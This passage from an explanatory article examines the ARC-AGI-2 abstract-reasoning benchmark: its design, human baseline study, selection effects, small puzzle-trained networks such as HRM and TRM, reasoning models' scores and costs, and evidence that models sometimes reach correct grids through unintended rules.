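| Fault in ARC-AGI-1 | Change in ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| Simple search could solve many tasks; the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private set | The evaluation sets contain no task that a 2020 entry solved |
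| Four contests used the same 100 private tasks, and entrants received about 10,000 scores on them | One hidden set supplies scores during a contest, and another decides the final ranking |
| The public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones | Average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between evaluation sets |
| The organizers had no consistent human results for the hidden tasks | They tested about 400 people in person |
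| The best human solvers scored over 97% without much effort | Tasks are harder and cover a wider range of difficulty |

Because the sets differed in difficulty, it was hard to tell whether a system did worse on the private tasks because it had overfitted or because those tasks were harder.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, more than three years after work on it began. It has 1,000 public training tasks of widely varying difficulty and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each. Newly written tasks went mainly into the hidden sets.

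### Rules that depend on each other

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need one main transformation, such as making objects fall, while ARC-AGI-2 tasks usually combine several. In one published task, the solver crops the grid to a frame, enlarges the coloured objects and fits them into holes of the same shape. In another, the solver has to place the objects in order, because each one's position depends on where the previous one went. In a third, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.

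Other tasks define a symbol and then use it. Public task e3721c99 includes coloured rectangles with holes in them, which serve as a key. Each one gives the colour for any shape that has the same number of holes. This is an invented, much smaller version:

```
Input                    Output
3 3 3 0 4 4 4 4 4        3 3 3 0 4 4 4 4 4
3 0 3 0 4 0 4 0 4        3 0 3 0 4 0 4 0 4
3 3 3 0 4 4 4 4 4        3 3 3 0 4 4 4 4 4
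1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1        1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
5 5 5 0 0 0 0 0 0        4 4 4 0 0 0 0 0 0
5 0 5 0 5 5 5 5 0        4 0 4 0 3 3 3 3 0
5 5 5 0 5 0 0 5 0        4 4 4 0 3 0 0 3 0
5 0 5 0 5 5 5 5 0        4 0 4 0 3 3 3 3 0
5 5 5 0 0 0 5 0 0        4 4 4 0 0 0 3 0 0
```

The key is above the blue line of 1s. The green rectangle (3) has one hole and the yellow one (4) has two. Below the line, the grey shape (5) on the left has two holes, so it becomes yellow. The one on the right encloses two black cells, but they form a single hole, so it becomes green. The colours, sizes and outlines of the grey shapes don't indicate their new colours, and a system that only looks for ways to move or reflect the shapes won't find the rule. With a key that had a red rectangle with one hole, the shape on the right would become red.

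Tasks like this one don't break Chollet's rule against learned symbols, because the symbols' meaning can be worked out from the grid. ARC Prize (2025) reports in its launch announcement that reasoning systems checked such tasks for symmetry and identified which elements were connected, but failed to treat the symbols as standing for anything.

### The human study

ARC Prize tested 407 people in San Diego between November 2024 and May 2025. Each worked alone at a computer for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for every task solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Many of these inputs were not included in the final benchmark. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. The results had no clear relationship with occupation or with experience in programming, mathematics or puzzles, which suggests that the tasks don't depend on specialised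 knowledge.

A candidate task advanced only if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within two tries. Chollet and colleagues add that two testers completed each task in the evaluation sets. The human score of 100% that ARC Prize reports is therefore a group score, which the selection rule guarantees.

The paper reports two figures for the average person. The first, 66%, is the share of all attempts at the final test inputs that succeeded, so tasks that more people attempted carry more weight. The second, 75%, is the average when every task counts equally. The launch announcement gives 60%.

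| Human score | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, two tries | 60.2% (public evaluation tasks) | 66% (paper) or 60% (launch announcement) |
| Group | 98.8% (at least one of about ten people, three tries) | 100% (at least two people, two tries) |
| Selected individuals | 97% and 98% (private tasks) | none published |

The launch announcement compares the 60% average on ARC-AGI-2 with 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, but participants had three tries on ARC-AGI-1. With two tries, the averages are almost the same. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are probably still harder, because participants had a much stronger incentive to solve them, and Chollet and colleagues write that people could solve many of the older tasks almost instantly.

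*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people averaged only about 53% on the semi-private tasks. An average of 4.8 people solved each of these tasks, and ARC Prize had said that about nine or ten attempted each. But the paper's totals average only 7.3 attempts per test input. If the semi-private tasks had the same number of attempts, people averaged 66% on them, the same as the paper's figure.

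The average may also understate what people can do with patience. Participants earned money for each solution and had a fixed amount of time, so they had an incentive to abandon hard tasks early, as the LessWrong post notes. The study counted a task as an attempt if someone viewed it for more than five seconds.

### The first AI scores

At launch, language models without long reasoning scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize estimated 4% for the best reasoning system, a version of o3-preview that cost $200 per task. (It put the cost of the human participants at $17 per task.) Chollet and colleagues give these semi-private scores from May 2025:

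| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium reasoning | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini, medium reasoning | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Wind's 2020 program | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

The ranking of these systems on ARC-AGI-2 means little. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, and o3-mini had scored 0.0% in the launch announcement two months earlier.

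### Did selection create the gap?

Choosing tasks that people solve and machines fail can produce a gap in scores even when neither is better overall. If a person and a machine each solve a random half of 100 tasks, the person will solve about 25 that the machine doesn't. If the test-maker keeps only those tasks, the person's score is 100% and the machine's is 0%.

ARC Prize also selected tasks that people could solve and programs could not, though less strictly than this. It discarded tasks that fewer than two people solved. It removed the tasks that the 2020 programs had solved, which partly explains Wind's score of 1.6%, and designed new ones around the weaknesses of reasoning systems. Its *ARC-AGI-2* page also mentions "existing AI testing" as part of the calibration.

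The LessWrong post points out that some tasks must have passed the human test by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, at least two will succeed about 26% of the time. More than 300 candidate tasks failed the test, so the candidates probably included many very hard tasks.

The post also suggests that some tasks may have several equally good answers, which would lower everyone's score. This seems a less likely explanation for the low human average, because two tries are enough to cover two possible answers and a contest entry later scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

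Selection can't account for the whole gap either. If the systems had failed the chosen tasks only by chance, a new system should have done much better on them. The public version of o3, which became available for testing after the launch, scored 3%, compared with 53% on ARC-AGI-1. People's average hardly changed between the two versions. The new tasks therefore contained something that was much harder for AI systems of the time than for people.

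The size of the gap between human and machine scores is less meaningful, because it compares a group's combined score of 100% with a single system's 3%. Pooling the answers of several AI systems would raise their score too. The average human score of 60% to 66% is the better comparison. *ARCANA* (2026), a later benchmark of 200 abstract reasoning tasks, reports both the average human score and the share of tasks solved by at least two people.

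The organizers say they deliberately select tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize defines the remaining distance to AGI by these tasks. In its report on the 2025 contest, it describes a cycle in which it studies each advance in AI and builds a new test around what machines still can't do. It quotes Chollet's view that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

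This is a good defence of ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that tasks favouring people over machines existed in 2025. It doesn't show how common they were, because ARC Prize looked only for such tasks. Li and colleagues' models had already beaten people on the 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks that people found hardest, so machines would have outscored people on a benchmark made of similar puzzles.

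## Small networks trained only on the puzzles

Most of the neural networks described so far had trained on large amounts of text, and many had also trained on thousands of generated puzzles. In 2025 several researchers instead trained networks from random weights, using only ARC tasks and altered copies of them. The best-known of these networks have between 76,000 and 27 million weights, while the language models in earlier sections have billions.

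The training data includes the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not their test outputs. The method therefore resembles test-time training, except that it does not start from a pretrained model.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million weights in two connected parts. One part updates slowly and is meant to plan, while the other updates more often and works out the details. Sapient based this design on how the brain processes information at different speeds. It reported that HRM scored 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

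An outer loop runs both parts repeatedly. Each pass produces a complete output grid and a score that determines whether to stop or continue. The next pass starts from the final internal state of the previous one.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports what happened when researchers changed one component at a time.

| Change | Result on the public evaluation tasks |
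|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two parts | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two passes through the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Up to 16 passes in training, but only one when answering | Over 15 points higher than with one pass in both |
| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |
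| Training on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations only | 31% instead of 41% |

The two-part design had attracted the most attention but contributed little. The outer loop and the altered copies of the puzzles contributed far more, and both mattered more during training than when the network answered.

On the semi-private tasks, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the ARC-AGI-1 score impressive for such a small network. The nine-point drop from the public score was somewhat large, but a network that had merely overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less.

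### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. TRM works with three sets of numbers: x represents the input grid, y represents the current answer, and z is a hidden state that stores intermediate results and doesn't correspond to any grid.

```
repeat up to 16 times:
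    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:   z = network(x, y, z)
        y = network(y, z)
    in training: compare y with the correct output, adjust the weights
```

The same network updates both the hidden state and the answer. It receives the input grid only when it updates the hidden state, and this difference is enough for it to tell the two tasks apart. Each pass runs the two-layer network 21 times, so 16 passes apply 672 layers in total, although the system learns weights for only two.

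TRM can change any cell of its answer on any pass, so it could draw a stray green cell in the border puzzle on one pass and remove it on the next.

Like HRM, TRM receives one input grid at a time rather than all of a task's demonstration pairs together. Each grid comes with a *task code*, a list of 512 numbers that training adjusts along with the network's weights. In the border puzzle, all three demonstration pairs would have the same code, and training would adjust the code and the network until that code led the network to draw green borders. The system then combines the code with the test input to produce its answer.

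Each task also has up to 1,000 copies that are rotated, reflected, recoloured or shifted. Each copy has its own code, and the system chooses its answers by a vote across the copies.

TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 after about three days of training on four Nvidia H100 graphics cards. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that TRM beat several large language models, including o3-mini, which scored 34.5% and 3.0%. The comparison favors TRM because its scores are for public tasks and o3-mini's are for semi-private ones. HRM scored lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, by almost as much as TRM's lead over o3-mini on ARC-AGI-1.

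Most of the paper's tests of individual design choices used difficult Sudoku puzzles. Using four layers instead of two lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because a larger network overfits on only 1,000 training puzzles. Such results may not carry over to ARC. The version that did best on Sudoku scored only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1 because it left out attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different cells.

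In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a slightly different trained version on ARC itself, with one guess per task. It scored 40% when it voted over 1,000 copies of each task, but 29.25% when it answered only the original. The repeated updates added much less, raising accuracy with voting from 38.25% after the first recursion step to 40.5% after the last. As with HRM, repetition seems to help mainly by improving what the network learns during training.

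### CompressARC

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC trains a new network for every task, using only that task. Each network has 76,000 weights, which start at random values.

CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the task, as Ferré's search program did, but it adjusts numbers gradually instead of trying combinations of operations. For the border puzzle, the description would consist of a small network, a message that specifies what to draw, and corrections for any cells the network gets wrong. CompressARC tries to minimize their combined length.

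ARC Prize describes its objective as the loss of a *variational autoencoder* (a network that learns to reconstruct data from a compact code) with an added penalty on the part that does the reconstructing. In general form, such an objective is:

```
L = KL( q(m) ‖ p(m) )  +  E_q[ −log₂ p_θ(known grids | m) ]  +  R(θ)
```

Here m is the message and θ is the network's weights. The first term is the number of bits the message takes. It compares q, the range of messages training has settled on, with p, a range fixed in advance, and is zero if the two are the same. The second term is the average number of bits needed to correct the network's grids, and falls to zero when the network gives the correct color of every known cell a probability of 100%. R(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the weights, so storing all the grids in the weights would shorten the rest of the description but increase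 R(θ).

The objective covers only the known grids, which are the demonstration pairs and the test input. The network also produces a grid for the missing test output. If the shortest description of the known grids captures the border rule, the same rule should produce the correct test output.

CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per task on an Nvidia RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. ARC Prize also gives a range of 20–34%, whose upper end probably refers to the easier training tasks. The system scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

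These scores are low compared with those of the larger systems, but CompressARC comes closest to the conditions Chollet wanted, because it isn't trained on any other puzzles. It does have built-in knowledge. The network is *equivariant*, meaning that certain changes to a puzzle, such as swapping two colours, change its answer in the same way, so it doesn't have to learn from examples that the choice of colours is arbitrary.

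### Vakde's transformer

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes an ordinary eight-layer transformer that nearly matches TRM without a refinement loop. Training it from scratch and answering the tasks took an hour and a half on one Nvidia RTX 5090. The 67 cents is the cost of renting that card for the whole run, not the cost per task.

Vakde's earlier model, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, learned to predict both the input and output grids, as CompressARC did. The newer model predicts only the outputs, which made training more stable, though the earlier model still scored about 40%.

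| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million, plus task codes | 41% | 5.0% | About 9 hours for 100 semi-private tasks |
| TRM | 7 million, plus task codes | 44.6% | 7.8% | About 3 days on four H100 cards |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per task on one RTX 4070 |
| Vakde's transformer | — | 44% | 7% | 1.5 hours on one RTX 5090 |

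The score depended most on two features, the task code and a three-dimensional encoding of each cell's position. Removing the task code lowered the score from 44% to 24%. Encoding position in one dimension, as in a line of text, lowered it by the same amount, which supports the view that networks struggled with ARC partly because text obscures a grid's layout.

Vakde argues that ARC Prize was too quick to credit the success of HRM and TRM to their loops. The transformer reached this score without a loop, but that doesn't mean the loop was useless in HRM, where going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The transformer also had advantages including a newer training method and a more varied mixture of puzzles.

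### Can these networks solve new tasks?

Because it relies on task codes, HRM can't answer a task until it has trained on that task's demonstration pairs and learned a code for them. A person who has solved some ARC puzzles can try a new one without this extra training. ARC Prize calls HRM's requirement a major limitation.

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested how much TRM depends on the codes by replacing them with a blank or randomly chosen code. Its score fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that each code may act as a key to a program for one task, with the shared network running that program.

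The zero score is weaker evidence against TRM than it appears, because TRM receives no demonstration pairs when it answers and the code is its main source of information about the rule. A person shown only the test input of the border puzzle couldn't solve it either. Vakde's transformer kept more than half its score without codes, but it had been trained without them and could learn to use other clues.

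These networks are also larger than their weight counts suggest, because the codes are trained too. Vakde objects that TRM's codes add more than 100 million trained numbers to its 7 million weights. With 960 tasks, about 1,000 copies of each and 512 numbers per code, the codes would add about 490 million. Only one code is used at a time, so Vakde suggests calling the 7 million "active" weights.

Some critics accused Vakde of training on the test. Vakde replied that this phrase means training on the test answers, which stayed hidden. Others objected that the earlier model had trained on the test inputs. Vakde answered that a system may learn from those inputs because ARC always gives them to the solver. ARC Prize likewise found no leaked answers in HRM's training.

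Vakde accepts that there is some merit in another criticism, that HRM, TRM and the transformer train on all the evaluation tasks together and can use what they learn from one task on the others. Test-time training usually handles one task at a time. When Vakde trained the transformer on each task separately, its score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's.

That result casts doubt on ARC Prize's conclusion that HRM gained little from learning across tasks. ARC Prize's experiment removed the 560 other training tasks, but HRM could still learn from all 400 evaluation tasks together. ARC Prize acknowledged this and guessed that training on each task alone would give a score of about 21%. If so, about half of HRM's 41% came from training on other puzzles. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also found that TRM depended heavily on earlier training on other puzzles. Hu and colleagues' vision network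 remained competitive without such training.

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) tested whether a trained TRM could adapt to tasks it had never seen. McGovern first trained a TRM on 1,280 public tasks for 48 hours on four H100 cards. It scored 10% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 contest computer could do only about 1/32 of that computation in the twelve hours allowed. Within this limit, McGovern gave the hidden tasks new codes and trained the whole network further on their demonstration pairs. The adapted network scored 6.67% on the semi-private tasks, equivalent to 8 of 120.

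TRM can therefore adapt to new tasks, but only by changing its weights. In preliminary tests, McGovern trained only the new codes and left the network unchanged, and the score was near zero. If the network had already learned a general set of operations, a new code should have been enough to select the right ones. The test was hard, however, because the network had trained on ARC-AGI-1 and the new tasks came from ARC-AGI-2. Two further attempts with different training data did worse on the semi-private tasks, scoring 4.25% with more puzzles and 1.27% with only hard ones.

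A network could avoid task codes by reading the demonstration pairs along with the test input. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that this worked well with larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but that task codes did much better on ARC's small set. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network with 150 million weights that learns from the pairs in this way. It was trained on a much wider collection of ARC-style puzzles, including generated ones. It scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, well below TRM, but took less than a second per task on one graphics card.

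## Reasoning models, their cost and what their scores show

Reasoning models adapt to new puzzles by writing out long intermediate reasoning, whereas HRM and TRM adapt by changing their weights. OpenAI previewed one of the first reasoning models, o1, in September 2024. Three months later its successor, o3-preview, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, commercial models' scores rose from about 3% in April 2025 to about 90% in July 2026.

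### Learning to reason from checked answers

Companies train these models partly by *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. It works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The companies keep their exact methods secret, but a simple version has three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
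2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training adjusts the weights to make the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable.

In symbols, with rᵢ for the reward of attempt i and r̄ for the average reward:

```
change in weights  ∝  Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)
```

Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole text of an attempt, and ∇ log p is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. If two of eight attempts are right, r̄ is 0.25. The update then weights ∇ log p by 0.75 for each right attempt, to make its text more probable, and by −0.25 for each wrong one, to make its text less probable.

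The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to specify how to reason. Attempts in which the model writes down intermediate results, tests a guess or goes back after a mistake succeed more often, so these habits become more common and the reasoning gets longer. According to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, companies use reinforcement learning but also train the models to imitate examples of human reasoning.

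Long reasoning lets a model adapt because everything it writes becomes input for its next forward pass. In the border puzzle, a model might write that the border could take the next number up, since pair 1 puts 3s around a 2. It then looks at pair 2, finds 3s around a 6, and writes that the idea is wrong. Later passes can read both the rejected rule and the surviving one, although no weight has changed. Like the added weights in test-time training, the text stores what the system has found out about this one task.

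It also gives the model far more computation. Each token the model generates takes one forward pass. A direct answer to a 5-by-5 puzzle takes about 30 tokens, while o3-preview averaged about 56,000 per attempt on ARC-AGI-1. The amount varies a lot, even on the same task. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

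Companies can also have the system recombine pieces of reasoning, perhaps with a second model to grade them, or run many attempts in parallel and take a vote. ARC Prize observed that accuracy rises as companies combine more of these methods, but efficiency falls steeply.

### o3-preview in December 2024

ARC Prize published its test of o3-preview on 20 December 2024. At OpenAI's direction, it ran the model at two settings, 6 and 1,024 attempts per task.

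| Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

On the semi-private tasks, the model used almost the same number of tokens per attempt at both settings, so the larger budget went into more attempts. With about 170 times as much computation, the failure rate fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, an average of 1.6 percentage points per doubling.

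The cost of these runs depends on which price list one uses, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. Willison recorded the first figure for the smaller public run, $6,677, which implies about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize later switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, which was ten times as high, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro. Applied to the semi-private token counts, the three prices give these costs:

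| Price used | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 attempts | Per task, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The smaller run qualified for the public leaderboard because it cost less than $10,000, but at the March 2025 price it would have cost about $20,000. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one of these tasks, so o3-preview was expensive by comparison on all three price lists.

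In his report on the test, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He thought earlier language models could only reapply programs they had memorized, whereas o3-preview could combine them into new ones. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each serving as a program written in ordinary language, while another model judged which ones looked promising.

Chollet had long recommended program search guided by a neural network, but he saw two weaknesses in this version of it. A computer can't run a chain of reasoning and check the result against the demonstration pairs, so the system depends on a model's judgement, which may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also believed that the system needed reasoning examples labelled by human experts and couldn't improve through its own practice the way a game-playing program can. The second objection is weaker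 where a program can check the answers, because a model can then learn from its own successful attempts.

He acknowledged that his account of the search was speculation, and the score could be interpreted in other ways. Dietterich, quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, called the score a very impressive leap but cautioned that too little was known about how o1 and o3 worked. ARC-AGI-1 was also close to being solved by other methods. According to the same ARC Prize report, a large ensemble of contest entries, each with a small computing budget, could score 81% on the private set.

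The most specific objection was that o3-preview had been trained on ARC tasks. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. That set is meant for training, and contest teams used it too. But ARC Prize had no version of the model without this training to compare, so it could not say how much of the score came from it. ARC Prize later described the training differently, as covering 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would include many of the public evaluation tasks and make the scores on that set hard to interpret, though not the scores on the semi-private set.

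### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the new model accepted images, used less computation, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some of them from the web.

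On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, most requests timed out, and o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, 82% of them correctly. ARC Prize refused to count this as a score because the easier tasks tend to finish first. That decision was sensible, since o3 later scored 60.8% at high effort.

The drop from 75.7% to 60.8% can't be attributed to the lack of ARC training alone, because OpenAI also changed the model and its computing budget. But a model with no direct training on ARC still scored twelve times as high as GPT-4o, at about 50 cents per task. Most of the advance must therefore have come from reasoning.

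### From 3% to 90% on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet had predicted that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30% even with a large budget. The released model did far worse than that, with 2.9% at medium effort. By June 2025, when ARC Prize had tested reasoning models from every major company, none had reached 10%, and it concluded that they shared a common limitation. These are some of the semi-private scores since then, for models without an outside loop:

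| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Summer 2025 | Grok 4 | 16% | $2 to $4 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | — |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 90.4% | — |

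The costs for Grok 4 come from The Decoder, and the GPT-5.2 Pro score from Land. The remaining figures are ARC Prize's own.

Claude Opus 5 also scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes these results as competitive with the previous leaders at a slightly higher cost, so Opus 5 was probably not the first model to get close to 90%. The average person solved about 66% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks in ARC Prize's study. Attention has since moved to the games of ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's September 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives no score for the grid puzzles.

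Newer models have little room to improve on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Opus 5 failed 6 of them at maximum effort and 11 at high effort, but only 3 at both settings. Most of its failures therefore look like inconsistency, and a second run might well fix them.

### Why a score needs a cost

A developer can raise a model's score by paying to run it more times on each task. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts at a task, and its wrong answers are all different. If it makes six attempts and submits the most common answer, it will be right whenever the right answer turns up at least twice, which happens 77% of the time. With 1,024 attempts it is almost certain to be right, so its score more than doubles although the model itself is no better at the puzzle.

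Voting stops helping when a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, because more attempts then make that wrong answer more likely to win. This may be why o3-preview still failed one task in eight after 1,024 attempts. More effort within each attempt also brings diminishing gains. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort, and the extra effort added two points on ARC-AGI-2.

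For these reasons, ARC Prize wants every score reported with its cost, and calls accuracy figures without a cost "marketing, not science". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and draws a line through each model's results at different levels of effort. A line that rises to the right means the developer got higher scores by spending more. A new model directly above an old one scores higher at the same cost.

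On ARC-AGI-2, o3 at high effort scored 6.5% in June 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% in November, both at about 80 cents per task, so extra spending can't explain the gain. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 came within about two points of Grok 4 at half the price. A higher price doesn't guarantee a better result, since o3-pro cost eight times as much per task as o3 at high effort and scored 1.5 points less.

Cost is still a crude measure of efficiency. It depends on the retail price of tokens, which companies can change at will, and the three price lists for o3-preview differ by a factor of ten for the same computation. It also leaves out training. If a company spent heavily on training a model to solve grid puzzles, the model would need less reasoning for each task, and the cost per task would fall. By Chollet's definition, the model would then be less intelligent on these tasks, because more of the solution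 would come from prior knowledge and practice.

### Signs of familiarity with ARC

One sign of such practice is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour numbering unprompted in late 2025. The prompt presented each grid as rows of whole numbers, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's official display assigns those colours to 3 and 6.

It is hard to say how much familiarity with ARC helped the model. The colour code appears in ARC's public files and in many articles and programs about the benchmark, so a model could learn it without practising on any puzzles, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a task's rule. ARC Prize believes that familiarity with ARC data helps models solve the puzzles, but says it can't measure by how much.

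ARC Prize's explanation is that a hidden test set no longer gives full protection. Keeping tasks secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they have seen. Thorough training on the public tasks therefore prepares a model for the hidden ones too, if the two sets are similar enough. ARC Prize calls this a new kind of overfitting and thinks it is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intend it.

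Based on this and on results in mathematics and programming, ARC Prize argued in January 2026 that reasoning models work reliably only when their training has covered the subject well and their answers can be checked. Human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

The contrast with people seems overstated. ARC is built on the assumption that people bring core knowledge to the puzzles, and most people reason better about familiar things. But the early scores on ARC-AGI-2 support the claim about models. Its tasks had the same format as those in ARC-AGI-1 and required no new facts, but their rules combined in less familiar ways. The score of o3 at medium effort fell from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

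### Right grids with the wrong rules

A model's explanations of its answers may show whether it relies on familiarity with the format. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claas Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the rule and the output grid for each of the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC, the set of simple puzzles grouped by concept. They then sorted the rules into those that expressed the idea the puzzle's designers intended, those that fitted the demonstration pairs in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the pairs.

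One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. An invented example shows how such a rule can succeed by accident:

```
Row        Middle colour    Second smallest number
2 5 8      5                5
5 2 8      2                5
```

The rule works for the first row only because its numbers happen to be in order. The numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, so recolouring the puzzle would break the rule. Claude's rule still gave the correct grid on the test input. In another puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, which fitted the demonstrations but produced a wrong answer.

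The results below are for medium reasoning effort, with one guess per test input. The models could write and run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids from text | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rule stated from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

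People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73% of the grids right on their first guess and gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 7% of those. So o3 got more grids right than people did, but gave such a rule for a larger share of them.

Accuracy was far lower when the tasks were presented as images, and without Python none of the three models got more than 6% of the grids right at this level of effort. They often misjudged the size of the grid. Python helped o3 because it let the model read the picture with image-processing software. But the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, in Gemini's case four times as often. Accuracy overstated the models' ability to find the intended ideas on text and understated it on images.

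The percentages make the comparison with people look more certain than it is. For about 19% of the correct grids that people produced, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules had been unintended, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7%. People also never saw the grids as numbers, so patterns in the numbers couldn't mislead them. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from text, but nobody has tested this.

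A stated rule may also differ from what the model actually did, but the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. When they ran a sample of 48 test inputs three times, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall proportions hardly changed, so the result describes a general tendency, but a single odd rule is weak evidence of how a model handles that puzzle.

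All three models date from the first half of 2025, when the best of them scored in single figures on ARC-AGI-2. In preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, Beger and colleagues also found signs of overfitting to the usual number codes. Nobody has published a full study of the rules that 2026 models give.

### Hidden tasks and the claim about knowledge

The later scores limit how much of the models' success unintended rules can explain. A rule that fits the demonstration pairs by accident succeeds only if it also gives the correct output for the test input, and many ARC-AGI-2 test inputs differ from the demonstrations in ways that make such rules fail. A model that scores 90% on hidden tasks must therefore usually find either the intended rule or one that gives the same results.

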